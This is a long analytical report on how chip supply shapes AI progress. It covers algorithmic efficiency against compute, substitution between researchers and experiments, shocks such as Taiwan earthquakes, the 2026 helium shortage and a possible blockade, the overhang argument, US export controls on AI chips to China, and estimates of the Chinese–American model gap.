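With algorithms improving sixfold a year, effective compute would still grow at 60 percent of its original rate, measured in logarithms as before, even if compute stopped growing. Halving compute growth, from 3.3 to about 1.8 times a year, would reduce the growth rate of effective compute by only 20 percent. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the same slowdown eventually reduces that rate by 50 percent, because algorithmic progress slows too.

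A one-time shortage also looks less serious by this measure. A laboratory with only half the compute it planned for a training run can make up the difference with about five months of algorithmic progress at the sixfold rate, or about eight months at the threefold rate. It is still behind where it would have been with all its chips, because it could have used the better algorithms on those too.

### Small training runs and large research budgets

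Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. He added that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. But he also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Laboratories need it for experiments, for generating artificial training data and for reinforcement learning, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language account of Kaplan's statement by 机器之心.

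In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, backslashN (2026) says that the limit of 10^26 FLOP includes the stages after pretraining. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that the word "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have exceeded the limit.

These claims are compatible because a final training run uses only a small part of a laboratory's compute. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours, which would cost roughly $205 million at late November 2026 rents. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The estimated 1.2 million H100-equivalents that Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could together have finished such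 a run in less than two and a half days.

A small final run can also benefit from compute used elsewhere. Experiments help researchers choose a better training method, and a large model can generate training data for a smaller one. If you count only the FLOP of the final run, these gains look like better algorithms. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of larger ones, partly for this reason.

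Kaplan's figures also suggest that some estimates of algorithmic progress are too low. Researchers outside the laboratories have to guess how much compute recent models used. If they guessed too high for 2025 and 2026, they attributed too much of those models' capabilities to compute and too little to algorithms.

OpenAI's models show how much training methods can add after pretraining. 机器之心 reports that GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), at about 0.904, and that o3's was only slightly lower, at 0.902. But on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4o scored 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149. GPT-4.5 scored only 137 despite a much lower loss of 0.876. Reinforcement learning probably explains much of the difference, but it also uses compute, so not all of the gain came from better algorithms.

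### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Laboratories need people to think of better algorithms and chips to test them. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. Suppose experimental compute becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to research labour. A laboratory that keeps its costs as low as possible will then use σ percent more labour for each unit of compute:

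σ = percentage change in (L ÷ E) ÷ percentage change in (price of E ÷ price of L),

where L is research labour and E is experimental compute. If σ is above 1, labour replaces compute fairly easily. If it is below 1, a shortage of either one severely limits what the other can achieve.

Economists often combine two such inputs with the formula

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

R is total research effort. The equal weights are an assumption. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes R = √(L × E). In the table, L, E and R all start at 1.

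| σ | Research effort with 10× labour, same compute | With 100× labour, same compute | Labour needed to make up for losing half the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 1.7× |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 2× |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | No amount is enough |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 | No amount is enough |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is 2, a laboratory that loses half its experimental compute can fully restore its research effort with 70 percent more labour. If σ is 0.5, even unlimited labour can't quite make up for the loss. With no loss of compute, unlimited labour could at most double research effort.

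Nobody has measured σ well. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. They found that the two replace each other easily in one version of their analysis, but not in another, which assumes that experiments have to get bigger as frontier models do. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, they need far fewer chips than if they must test every idea at nearly full scale. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

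Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue that settling the debate requires experiments. A laboratory could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress, though Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labour would be cheaper, as would asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is another source of evidence, because the company now reports how it allocates its compute.

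The case where σ is 1 has already changed how some people read METR's assessment of Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&amp;D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If AI made research labour ten times as productive, progress would be 3.5 times as fast with the same compute, and ten times as fast if the laboratory also used ten times as much research compute. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to add compute as its researchers became more productive. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the speed-up from METR's figure of 80 percent to less than half.

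*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. This is consistent with Tadepalli's account, because a laboratory can use more compute for experiments without making its final training runs grow faster. But Tadepalli infers the increase in experiment compute largely from Anthropic's incentives, which is weaker evidence than a record of how many chips its researchers used.

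### Innovations that needed few chips

Past research offers another way to judge how much compute algorithmic progress requires. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total FLOP of the experiments in the paper that introduced it and the combined speed of the chips that ran them.

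Many important ideas needed little total computation and no especially fast hardware. The experiments that produced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight older Nvidia chips. At 40 percent utilisation, one H100 could repeat them in about 28 hours. ZeRO, a method for spreading a large model across many chips, took a negligible number of FLOP to develop but required hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

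Barnett then considered two possible caps, one equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 and the other set at eight H100s. Each would have excluded only about half of the innovations. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The computing requirements for developing new algorithms are rising, though. Among innovations that used more than a negligible number of FLOP, the total number used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the speed of the hardware grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year. If this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will require about 1,000 H100s, and those with substantial experiments will typically use about 10^24 FLOP. Both figures would still be 10 to 100 times smaller than what companies used to train frontier models in 2025.

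Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later work that tested whether an idea still helped in larger models. They also leave out the earlier research behind each idea, the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI, and all innovations after pretraining. Progress could therefore have taken more compute than the figures show. But researchers under a cap would probably waste less compute and choose ideas that need less of it to test, so they might still have found some of the excluded innovations.

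### Innovations that matter more at large scale

Counting innovations gives a minor change to a training recipe the same weight as the transformer. Suppose all 36 innovations together make training 1,000 times as efficient, and a cap excludes half of them. If all 36 are equally valuable, the remaining half still makes training about 32 times as efficient. If the excluded half contributes 80 percent of the gain, measured in logarithms, the remaining half makes training only four times as efficient. Barnett did not measure the value of each innovation, so the study doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

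Some innovations are also worth more in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues report that Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated that algorithmic progress multiplied pretraining efficiency by about 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at frontier scale. At those rates, small runs would become about 8 times as efficient over five years and large ones about 98 times. A researcher with eight chips could therefore discover a method without seeing most of its value, and a laboratory that could not train large models would gain less from it.

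Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 100 changes nothing, because there is not enough compute to use the better algorithms. If T then doubles to 20, capability rises to 400. In this case, algorithms can't make up for missing chips for long, and the sixfold gains in the earlier table would not continue once compute stopped growing.

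Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected more chips every year. In a long shortage, they would have more reason to look for methods that improve small runs, as university researchers already do. Such progress seems possible, given how much better algorithms have sped up training to the level of GPT-2, a model that is very small by current standards. According to Cunningham and colleagues, they cut the training time needed to match its pretraining loss by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of roughly 2.5 per year.

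### AI researchers also run on chips

When AI agents do research, a chip shortage reduces the labour available for research as well as the number of experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

A laboratory that loses half its chips can run half as many experiments. It keeps all its researchers if they are people, but if AI agents do all the research, it also loses half its researchers. In the formula for research effort, halving both labour and compute halves the result, whatever the value of σ. More efficient models can make up for some of the loss by letting each chip run more agents.

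For now, agents may need far fewer chips than the experiments they run. Epoch AI's estimates imply that a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6 can produce about 10,000 output tokens a second when each request has 128,000 tokens of input. If each agent writes 50 tokens a second, one rack can run 200 agents. Running 10,000 agents would take 50 racks, equivalent to about 9,000 H100 chips, or less than 1 percent of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. Even if a frontier model needed ten times as much compute, the agents would use less than 10 percent of Anthropic's total. A laboratory could therefore have plenty of agents and still lack the chips to test its ideas.

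Extra labour has so far sped up individual tasks much more than overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast speeds up overall AI progress by only 15 to 20 percent, partly because research involves more than engineering.

In a test that METR published in July 2026, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speed-up, and its returns fell more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one narrow task, but they suggest that running more agents doesn't replace good ideas.

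Better judgement could reduce the compute needed for experiments, because researchers would test fewer bad ideas. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared AI and human decisions about research, Claude Mythos Preview beat the human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how much AI must help researchers for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. In their model, this happens when

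(return to research) × (gain in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because both roughly tripled each year. A model gains 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index when the natural logarithm of its effective compute rises by 1. To reach the threshold, each point must therefore raise research effort by about 15 percent. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive, which works out at about 9 percent for each of the 16 points gained since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9 percent is probably too high, so they conclude that AI has not reached the threshold, though its contribution is growing.

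The threshold depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the return to research is about 1.6 and the threshold falls to roughly 9 percent, almost the same as the estimated gain. But research inputs have probably grown faster than threefold a year since laboratories began using coding agents, which would push the threshold back up. A shortage of chips for experiments would also mean that each index point adds less research effort, because better agents could test fewer of their ideas.

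## What a sudden loss of chip supply would do

If every AI chip factory stopped work tomorrow, AI companies would still have all the chips they had already installed. When the world's stock grows 3.3 times a year and no chips wear out, the share of it that is less than a year old is

1 − (1 ÷ 3.3) = 70 percent.

A one-year halt in chip production would keep the stock of compute from growing another 3.3 times in the following year, but it would not take away any existing compute.

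### Lost production and lost chips

The table compares a production halt with a disaster that destroys installed chips. It starts from the 53 million H100-equivalents projected earlier for the end of 2026 and assumes yearly additions otherwise grow by a factor of 2.5.

| Scenario | Stock at start of 2027 (millions) | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 53 | 137 | 345 |
| Production stops for all of 2027, then resumes a year behind schedule | 53 | 53 | 137 |
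| A disaster destroys half the installed chips, but production continues | 27 | 110 | 318 |

Losing installed chips would be worse at first than a year without production, because training runs would stop and customers would lose service. But at the 2027 rate of production, factories would replace the 27 million lost chips in about four months. A year without production would do no visible damage on the first day, but it would leave the field with far less compute at the end of 2027 and 2028. Chip failures would add a little to the loss, shrinking the stock by about 2.7 million if 5 percent failed during the halt.

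The time horizon model of Whitfill and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the effect on AI progress. Suppose a laboratory's research compute has been growing by a factor of 3.3 a year and then stays flat for a year, and that doubling the number of experiments normally doubles algorithmic progress. Algorithms would improve about two-thirds as much as usual on a log scale. Training compute would not grow at all, so total progress would be about a third of normal, and the time horizon would grow by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 3.3.

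The leading laboratories might lose less than this during a halt, because they could buy or rent chips from the many other users of AI compute.

### Earthquakes in Taiwan

Taiwan has frequent earthquakes, and TSMC's factories have recovered quickly from the recent ones. TSMC (2024) told investors that after a magnitude 7.2 earthquake on 3 April 2024, more than 70 percent of its tools were working again within 10 hours, and all of them were by the end of the third day.

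A magnitude 6.4 earthquake on 21 January 2025 ruined some of the wafers TSMC was processing. TSMC (2025) estimated its loss at NT$5.3 billion (about $160 million) after insurance, but did not change its outlook for the year. The earthquake affected between 10,000 and 20,000 wafers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers*. TSMC made about 37,000 wafers a day, so the loss was at most about half a day's output. The share of AI chips lost may have been larger, because one of the affected sites makes 3-nanometre wafers. If all 20,000 had been 3-nanometre wafers, the loss would have been four or five days of 3-nanometre production at the rate of late 2025.

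A magnitude 7.0 earthquake followed on 27 December 2025. TSMC evacuated a few factories, and supply-chain sources expected nearly full production as early as 29 December, according to TrendForce's *7.0 Quake Hits* (2025).

TSMC reported no structural damage to its factories after the earthquakes of April 2024 and January 2025. If an earthquake wrecked a factory, replacing it would take years.

### Helium and gas after the attack on Iran

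The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 tested the supply chain more severely. Iranian attacks stopped gas production at Ras Laffan in Qatar, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which Qatar ships its gas. The world lost about a third of its helium supply. Helium is a by-product of natural gas production, and chipmakers use it to cool wafers, among other things.

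Taiwan looked especially vulnerable. In 2025, Qatar supplied nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases, which include helium, up from 46 percent in 2021, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). Yet chip production continued normally. In April, TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said the company had several suppliers and a safety stock, and expected no near-term impact (AFP, *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'*, 2026). In June, TSMC still expected no significant impact, and the European chipmakers Infineon and STMicroelectronics reported none, according to *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* (Petroni and Orru).

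Before the war, the world had more helium than it needed, with about 184 million cubic metres of supply in 2025 and 170 million of demand (Fortune, 2026). Losing a third of that supply would leave about 123 million a year, 47 million short of demand. One storage cavern in Texas can hold more than 85 million. Chipmakers use only about a quarter of the world's helium, or some 43 million cubic metres, so 123 million is almost three times what they need.

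Chipmakers could also afford to outbid other users of helium, because it is a tiny part of the cost of a chip, and they kept buying when spot prices more than doubled. TSMC recycles 80 to 90 percent of the helium it uses, according to TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update*. New suppliers provided part of the rest. By July, the United States had become the main source of helium and other rare gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, although a temporary Chinese export ban also disrupted trade, according to Wang (2026), *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*.

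Suppliers put chipmakers and hospitals ahead of scientists and halved deliveries to some research laboratories, according to Physics Today's *Helium users brace as shortages begin* (2026). Some Japanese laboratories without recycling equipment had to shut down instruments. CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* reported that the world was still short of helium in October. The shock therefore lasted much longer for other users than chipmakers' results would suggest.

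The war also threatened Taiwan's electricity supply. Taiwan generated nearly 48 percent of its electricity from liquefied natural gas in 2025, and 34 percent of that gas came from Qatar, according to *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), a study by the French think tank Ifri. Qatari gas therefore fueled about 16 percent of Taiwan's power. Taiwan keeps only 11 days of gas in reserve.

No Qatari gas reached Taiwan in April or May. American deliveries from March to May rose to 1.33 million tonnes, from 0.44 million a year earlier, according to S&P Global (2026). That increase equalled about half of what Qatar delivered in the first three months of 2026. Taiwan had to find the rest elsewhere while the regional spot price was often about twice its pre-war level. The government spent an extra $620 million on spot cargoes and had a 40-day coal reserve, according to *The Iran Conflict Illuminates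 Taiwan's Unique Energy Security Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

Taiwan had no power shortages up to early May and had secured enough gas to last through September, according to its economics ministry, cited in Bloomberg's *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026). If power had run short, chip factories would probably have been among the last to lose it. Oxford Economics' *Silicon's Achilles heel is energy supply* (2026) notes that the authorities have tended to protect strategic industries and let households and other manufacturers bear the burden.

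Most of this evidence comes from companies and governments that want to reassure customers, and small production losses could have gone unreported. But TSMC raised its revenue forecast during the year, which makes a large loss unlikely. The chip industry got through the disruption because it could still buy helium and gas elsewhere. Akimitsu points out that a higher price for a minor input barely changes the cost of the final product, so the danger is losing the input altogether.

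### A blockade of Taiwan or a war over it

A blockade of Taiwan could stop supplies from reaching its chip factories and chips from leaving them. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimated the effects of a year-long blockade and of a year-long war between the United States and China, assuming that industries would cut production in line with their supply of chips.

| Effect in the first year | Blockade | War |
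|---|---|---|
| Output of advanced electronics (outside China in a war) | −60% | −75% |
| Output of other goods that use chips (outside China in a war) | −30% | −65% |
| World GDP | −5.3% | −9.6% |

A full year is a simplifying assumption. Bloomberg Economics expects a blockade to end much sooner and considers a war of a few months plausible. It thinks both are unlikely for now.

The supply of AI chips could fall further than the supply of advanced electronics in general. Bloomberg Economics says Taiwan has 62 percent of the world's capacity for cutting-edge logic chips, but TSMC does close to 90 percent of the advanced packaging that AI chips need, mostly in Taiwan. AI chips can't be finished without this packaging, so even if factories elsewhere kept making logic dies and memory, output could fall to little more than the roughly 10 percent that other companies package.

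Electricity would limit how long Taiwan's chip factories could run during a blockade. *Report Launch* (2025) describes 26 war games that CSIS played to study one. If no ships got through, Taiwan's coal would run out in the ninth week and electricity production would fall to 20 percent of normal, enough only for emergency services. Defense News (2025) reported that all manufacturing, including chipmaking, would stop at that level. If Taiwan had built up its stocks beforehand, it would still have 80 percent of its electricity in week eight.

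In one of the games, American and Taiwanese convoys broke through, but more than 100 merchant ships were lost. Electricity fell to 35 percent and recovered within 20 weeks. A milder scenario in a study published by Rhodium Group lasts only several weeks, and American warships escort commercial vessels through without incident. Six weeks without production would reduce a year's output by about 12 percent, or 10 million H100-equivalents at the rate assumed for 2027.

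How quickly supply recovers depends mostly on whether the factories survive. Bloomberg Economics expects that restarting exports could take months even if they do. If the factories are lost, other companies would have to replace TSMC. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that those companies would need 20 months to catch up, and another that world production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

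Suppose a war at the start of 2027 cut AI chip production to a tenth of its 2026 rate for 20 months. The world would then have about 59 million H100-equivalents at the end of August 2028, compared with about 275 million without the war. No shortage so far has slowed the whole field nearly that much.

It is less clear which country would gain an advantage, because both the United States and China depend heavily on Taiwan. The same post argues that the United States might keep much of its lead because it would stop selling chips to China and would still have TSMC's Arizona factory and Intel. Whether it did would depend on how quickly each country could expand production at home, which the post does not model.

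### A shock as time for safety research

A long halt would delay more powerful AI models, and safety researchers could use the time to study the existing ones. But governments can choose the timing only if they cut off supply deliberately. An earthquake or a war could halt it years before the extra time would be most useful, or after a dangerous model already exists.

A supply shock also harms people and industries outside frontier AI development. The helium shortage stopped some scientific instruments while AI chip production continued. A war over Taiwan would cut the supply of cars, computers and phones and could cost the world economy about $10.6 trillion in a year. The richest AI laboratories could outbid hospitals, universities and start-ups for existing chips, so safety researchers outside those laboratories might lose access to compute before frontier training slowed much.

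Rivalry between states could also use up the extra time. *Taiwan war timelines* warns that if governments came to see AI as decisive during a war, they might attack factories and data centres and develop AI in secret, leaving little room for safety research or cooperation. Such attacks could also delay advanced AI considerably by destroying installed chips as well as new production.

Fear of AI progress could cause a supply shock. An analysis published by Lawfare argues that Beijing might try to slow American AI development if it believed the United States was close to a breakthrough. It also says that nobody outside China can easily tell what its leaders believe about this, so the risk is hard to estimate.

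### The overhang argument

During a shortage, researchers keep having ideas they can't test at full scale, and customers keep placing orders that factories can't fill. According to the overhang argument, progress could therefore jump when chips become available again, and the shortage would have delayed progress very little in the long run. A jump could also be more dangerous than steady progress, because people would have less time to adapt to each new model.

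The size of the jump would depend on how fast the missing chips arrive. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, researchers would make about four months' worth of normal progress during a one-year halt. If all the missing chips arrived the day after the halt ended, using the better algorithms on the larger stock of chips would add about six months' worth almost at once, leaving the field two months behind where it would have been without the halt.

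If the factories instead restarted at their old output, the stock of chips would stay a year behind. AI progress would be about eight months behind at the end of the halt and would not jump afterward. The gap would slowly widen to a full year, because researchers would already have found the easier ideas during the halt and further ones would need more experiments.

Factories would struggle to make up a year's lost production. In the earlier B200 example, memory limited output to 100,000 chips a month, while packaging would have allowed 120,000. If memory makers stockpiled their output throughout a one-year packaging halt, production could then rise to 120,000 chips a month, 20,000 more than before the halt. At that rate, making up the missing 1.2 million chips would take five years. Companies could catch up faster if they finished new packaging plants during the halt. They would also need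 enough money, electricity and data centre space to use the chips.

The jump could be larger than the model predicts if researchers found methods that work well only in large training runs. Under the extreme formula described earlier, doubling compute would quadruple capability.

But researchers would first have to find out which of their saved ideas work at that scale, because some that looked promising in small tests would fail in large ones. They often need the result of one experiment to design the next, so a laboratory with twice as many chips can't simply run a year's missed experiments in six months. Safety researchers would keep whatever they had learned during the halt, even if AI developers later caught up.

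An overhang is therefore most likely after a short interruption that leaves factories intact and lets companies stockpile parts. If a war destroyed TSMC's factories, the chip supply would recover slowly, so AI developers couldn't quickly make up the lost time.

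## What happens when governments decide who may buy AI chips

An export control is a government rule that forbids a sale abroad or requires a licence for it. Unlike a factory shutdown, it doesn't stop production, so chips denied to some buyers can go to others. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, which makes China the closest thing to an experiment on how a lasting shortage affects AI development. The experiment is imperfect because Chinese companies bought many chips before each rule took effect and rent others abroad, and in 2026 their own government also limited imports.

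### American controls from 2022 to 2025

The October 2022 controls covered advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, describes these controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The equipment rules act more slowly than the chip rules, but they also limit how many chips China can make for itself.

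A chip needed a licence under the 2022 rules only if it exceeded two limits, one on its speed and one on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, and sold it to Chinese customers. In October 2023, the bureau dropped the limit on connections and based its main test on total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number.

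The H100 and H800 both score about 15,800, far above the new limit of 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400 but has enough fast memory to run large models well.

The 2023 rules also required licences for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. The bureau restated this requirement in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

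In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and to more kinds of chipmaking equipment. HBM is an effective target because every advanced AI chip needs it and nearly all of it comes from outside China.

American policy changed several times in 2025. In January, the outgoing Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have required licences for AI chips worldwide. In May, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also stopped sales of the H20 chip to China in April and reversed that decision in July, as Becher reported in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.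 In September, it extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they own, then suspended that rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025).

### Licences for the H200

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Before then, the bureau presumed it would refuse licences for such chips. It now considers each application on its merits if the chip's processing performance score is below 21,000 and its memory moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both conditions, but the B200, which is about 2.5 times as fast, does not.

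An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. Exports of a chip to China also can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. IFP estimates that Nvidia had sold about 2.1 million H200s by the end of 2025 and that three-quarters of them were in the United States. The limit would then be

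2.1 million × 0.75 × 0.5 = about 790,000 chips.

IFP allows for higher American sales and estimates a maximum of about one million chips. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million by January.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026) reported that the United States had approved more sales than had taken place, in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*.

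China also required licences to import the chips. In August, it allowed the first H200s to reach ByteDance and Tencent, two of its largest internet companies, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of those chips had to stay outside mainland China. Meanwhile, Kessler was pressing his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. By then, Chinese import policy was probably limiting H200 deliveries at least as much as American policy.

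### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company could also rent restricted chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, because the older controls covered shipments of chips and not their use over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted this from 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

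Morrison Foerster reports that the threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million. This equals about 760 H100s, which would need more than ten years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP at the speed and utilisation assumed earlier. The limit is therefore low enough to prevent frontier training on new chips in any one data centre, and sites that work together count as one. A data centre already above the limit has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt.

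The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is an American company. It gives some foreign chip designers fewer ways to show that an advanced chip made for them at a company such as TSMC is not a controlled AI chip. It formally repeals the worldwide framework of January 2025.

Some remote access remains legal. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that Chinese companies can build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to bring remote access under the export control law, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

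### How short of chips Chinese developers are

IFP estimates that a million H200s would give Chinese laboratories about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture in 2026. That implies domestic output of about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or less than 1 percent of the 33 million that the world would add that year under the earlier projection. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, gave a higher estimate in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025). He put the computing power of Huawei's chips at about 5 percent of Nvidia's output in 2025, falling to about 2 percent in 2027 as Nvidia's chips improve faster. By either estimate, China's output is far below what its companies want to buy.

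Smuggling adds to this supply. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips that together use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, about four-fifths of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, ended up in China. With rented chips included, China's total compute is much larger than its domestic output suggests, and much harder to measure.

Chinese developers have described the shortage themselves. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In January 2026, Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI put a huge amount of compute into research on its next models, while serving customers used up most of Qwen's. His remark suggests that the shortage was reducing experiments. Both men had some reason to blame chips when their models trailed American ones, but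 their accounts fit the production estimates.

The best-known case of a delayed Chinese model is DeepSeek's R2, which the company had intended to release in May 2025. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei's Ascend chips. The training run kept failing for technical reasons, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the model. By this account, export controls contributed to the delay indirectly, by giving China a reason to promote a substitute that was not ready.

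Reuters, citing The Information, had given a different explanation in June 2025, that Liang was dissatisfied with R2's performance. Failed training runs could have caused this, so both accounts may be true. The June report also warned that a shortage of Nvidia chips in China would make it hard for cloud companies to offer R2 to many customers, which would limit R2's use rather than its development.

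### Measures of the gap between Chinese and American models

The gap is usually given as the time since the leading American models reached the level that the best Chinese model has now. Estimates from late 2026 range from three months to nine:

- Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The calculation uses scores that the firm Artificial Analysis combines from many benchmarks.
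- Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models' performance in cybersecurity.
- Other reports put the gap at up to nine months.

The difference is partly due to what the tests cover. A combined score includes many short tasks on which several companies' models do almost equally well, while breaking into a computer system takes a long series of correct steps. Developers can also tune a model for well-known benchmarks, so that its general score overstates how well it handles unfamiliar problems.

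The estimate also depends on which American models are included. Raschka compared Kimi with models that anyone can use, but the leading American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released or have made available only to selected partners. Including those would make the gap longer. A gap measured in months also jumps whenever either country releases a new model, so two estimates made a few weeks apart can differ even if they use the same method.

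By Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed models, twice as far behind as Kimi. Amazon designs its own AI chips and faces no export controls, so models can trail the frontier for reasons other than a chip shortage. Chinese developers also seem to be getting unusually good results from the chips they have.

### How much of the gap comes from chips

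A rough calculation shows how large a gap a shortage of compute alone would cause. Suppose Chinese and American laboratories have equally good algorithms, but the Americans have D times as much compute. If effective compute grows by a factor of G a year, the Chinese laboratories reach any given level late by

ln(D) ÷ ln(G) years.

The table shows the compute disadvantage that would produce each measured gap, calculated by reversing the formula. G is set at 15 by multiplying compute growth of 2.5 times a year by the sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimate.

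| Measured gap | Compute disadvantage that would produce it |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 times |
| 6 months | 3.9 times |
| 7 months | 4.9 times |
| 9 months | 7.6 times |

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* found in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in its dataset and China about 15 percent. A fivefold disadvantage would put China about seven months behind, close to Epoch AI's figure for the gap in cybersecurity. If algorithms improve only threefold a year, the expected gap is almost ten months. National totals only roughly show what one laboratory can use, but the calculation suggests that a lack of chips could explain the entire gap in cybersecurity. It also suggests that something else has helped Chinese models come within three months on general benchmarks.

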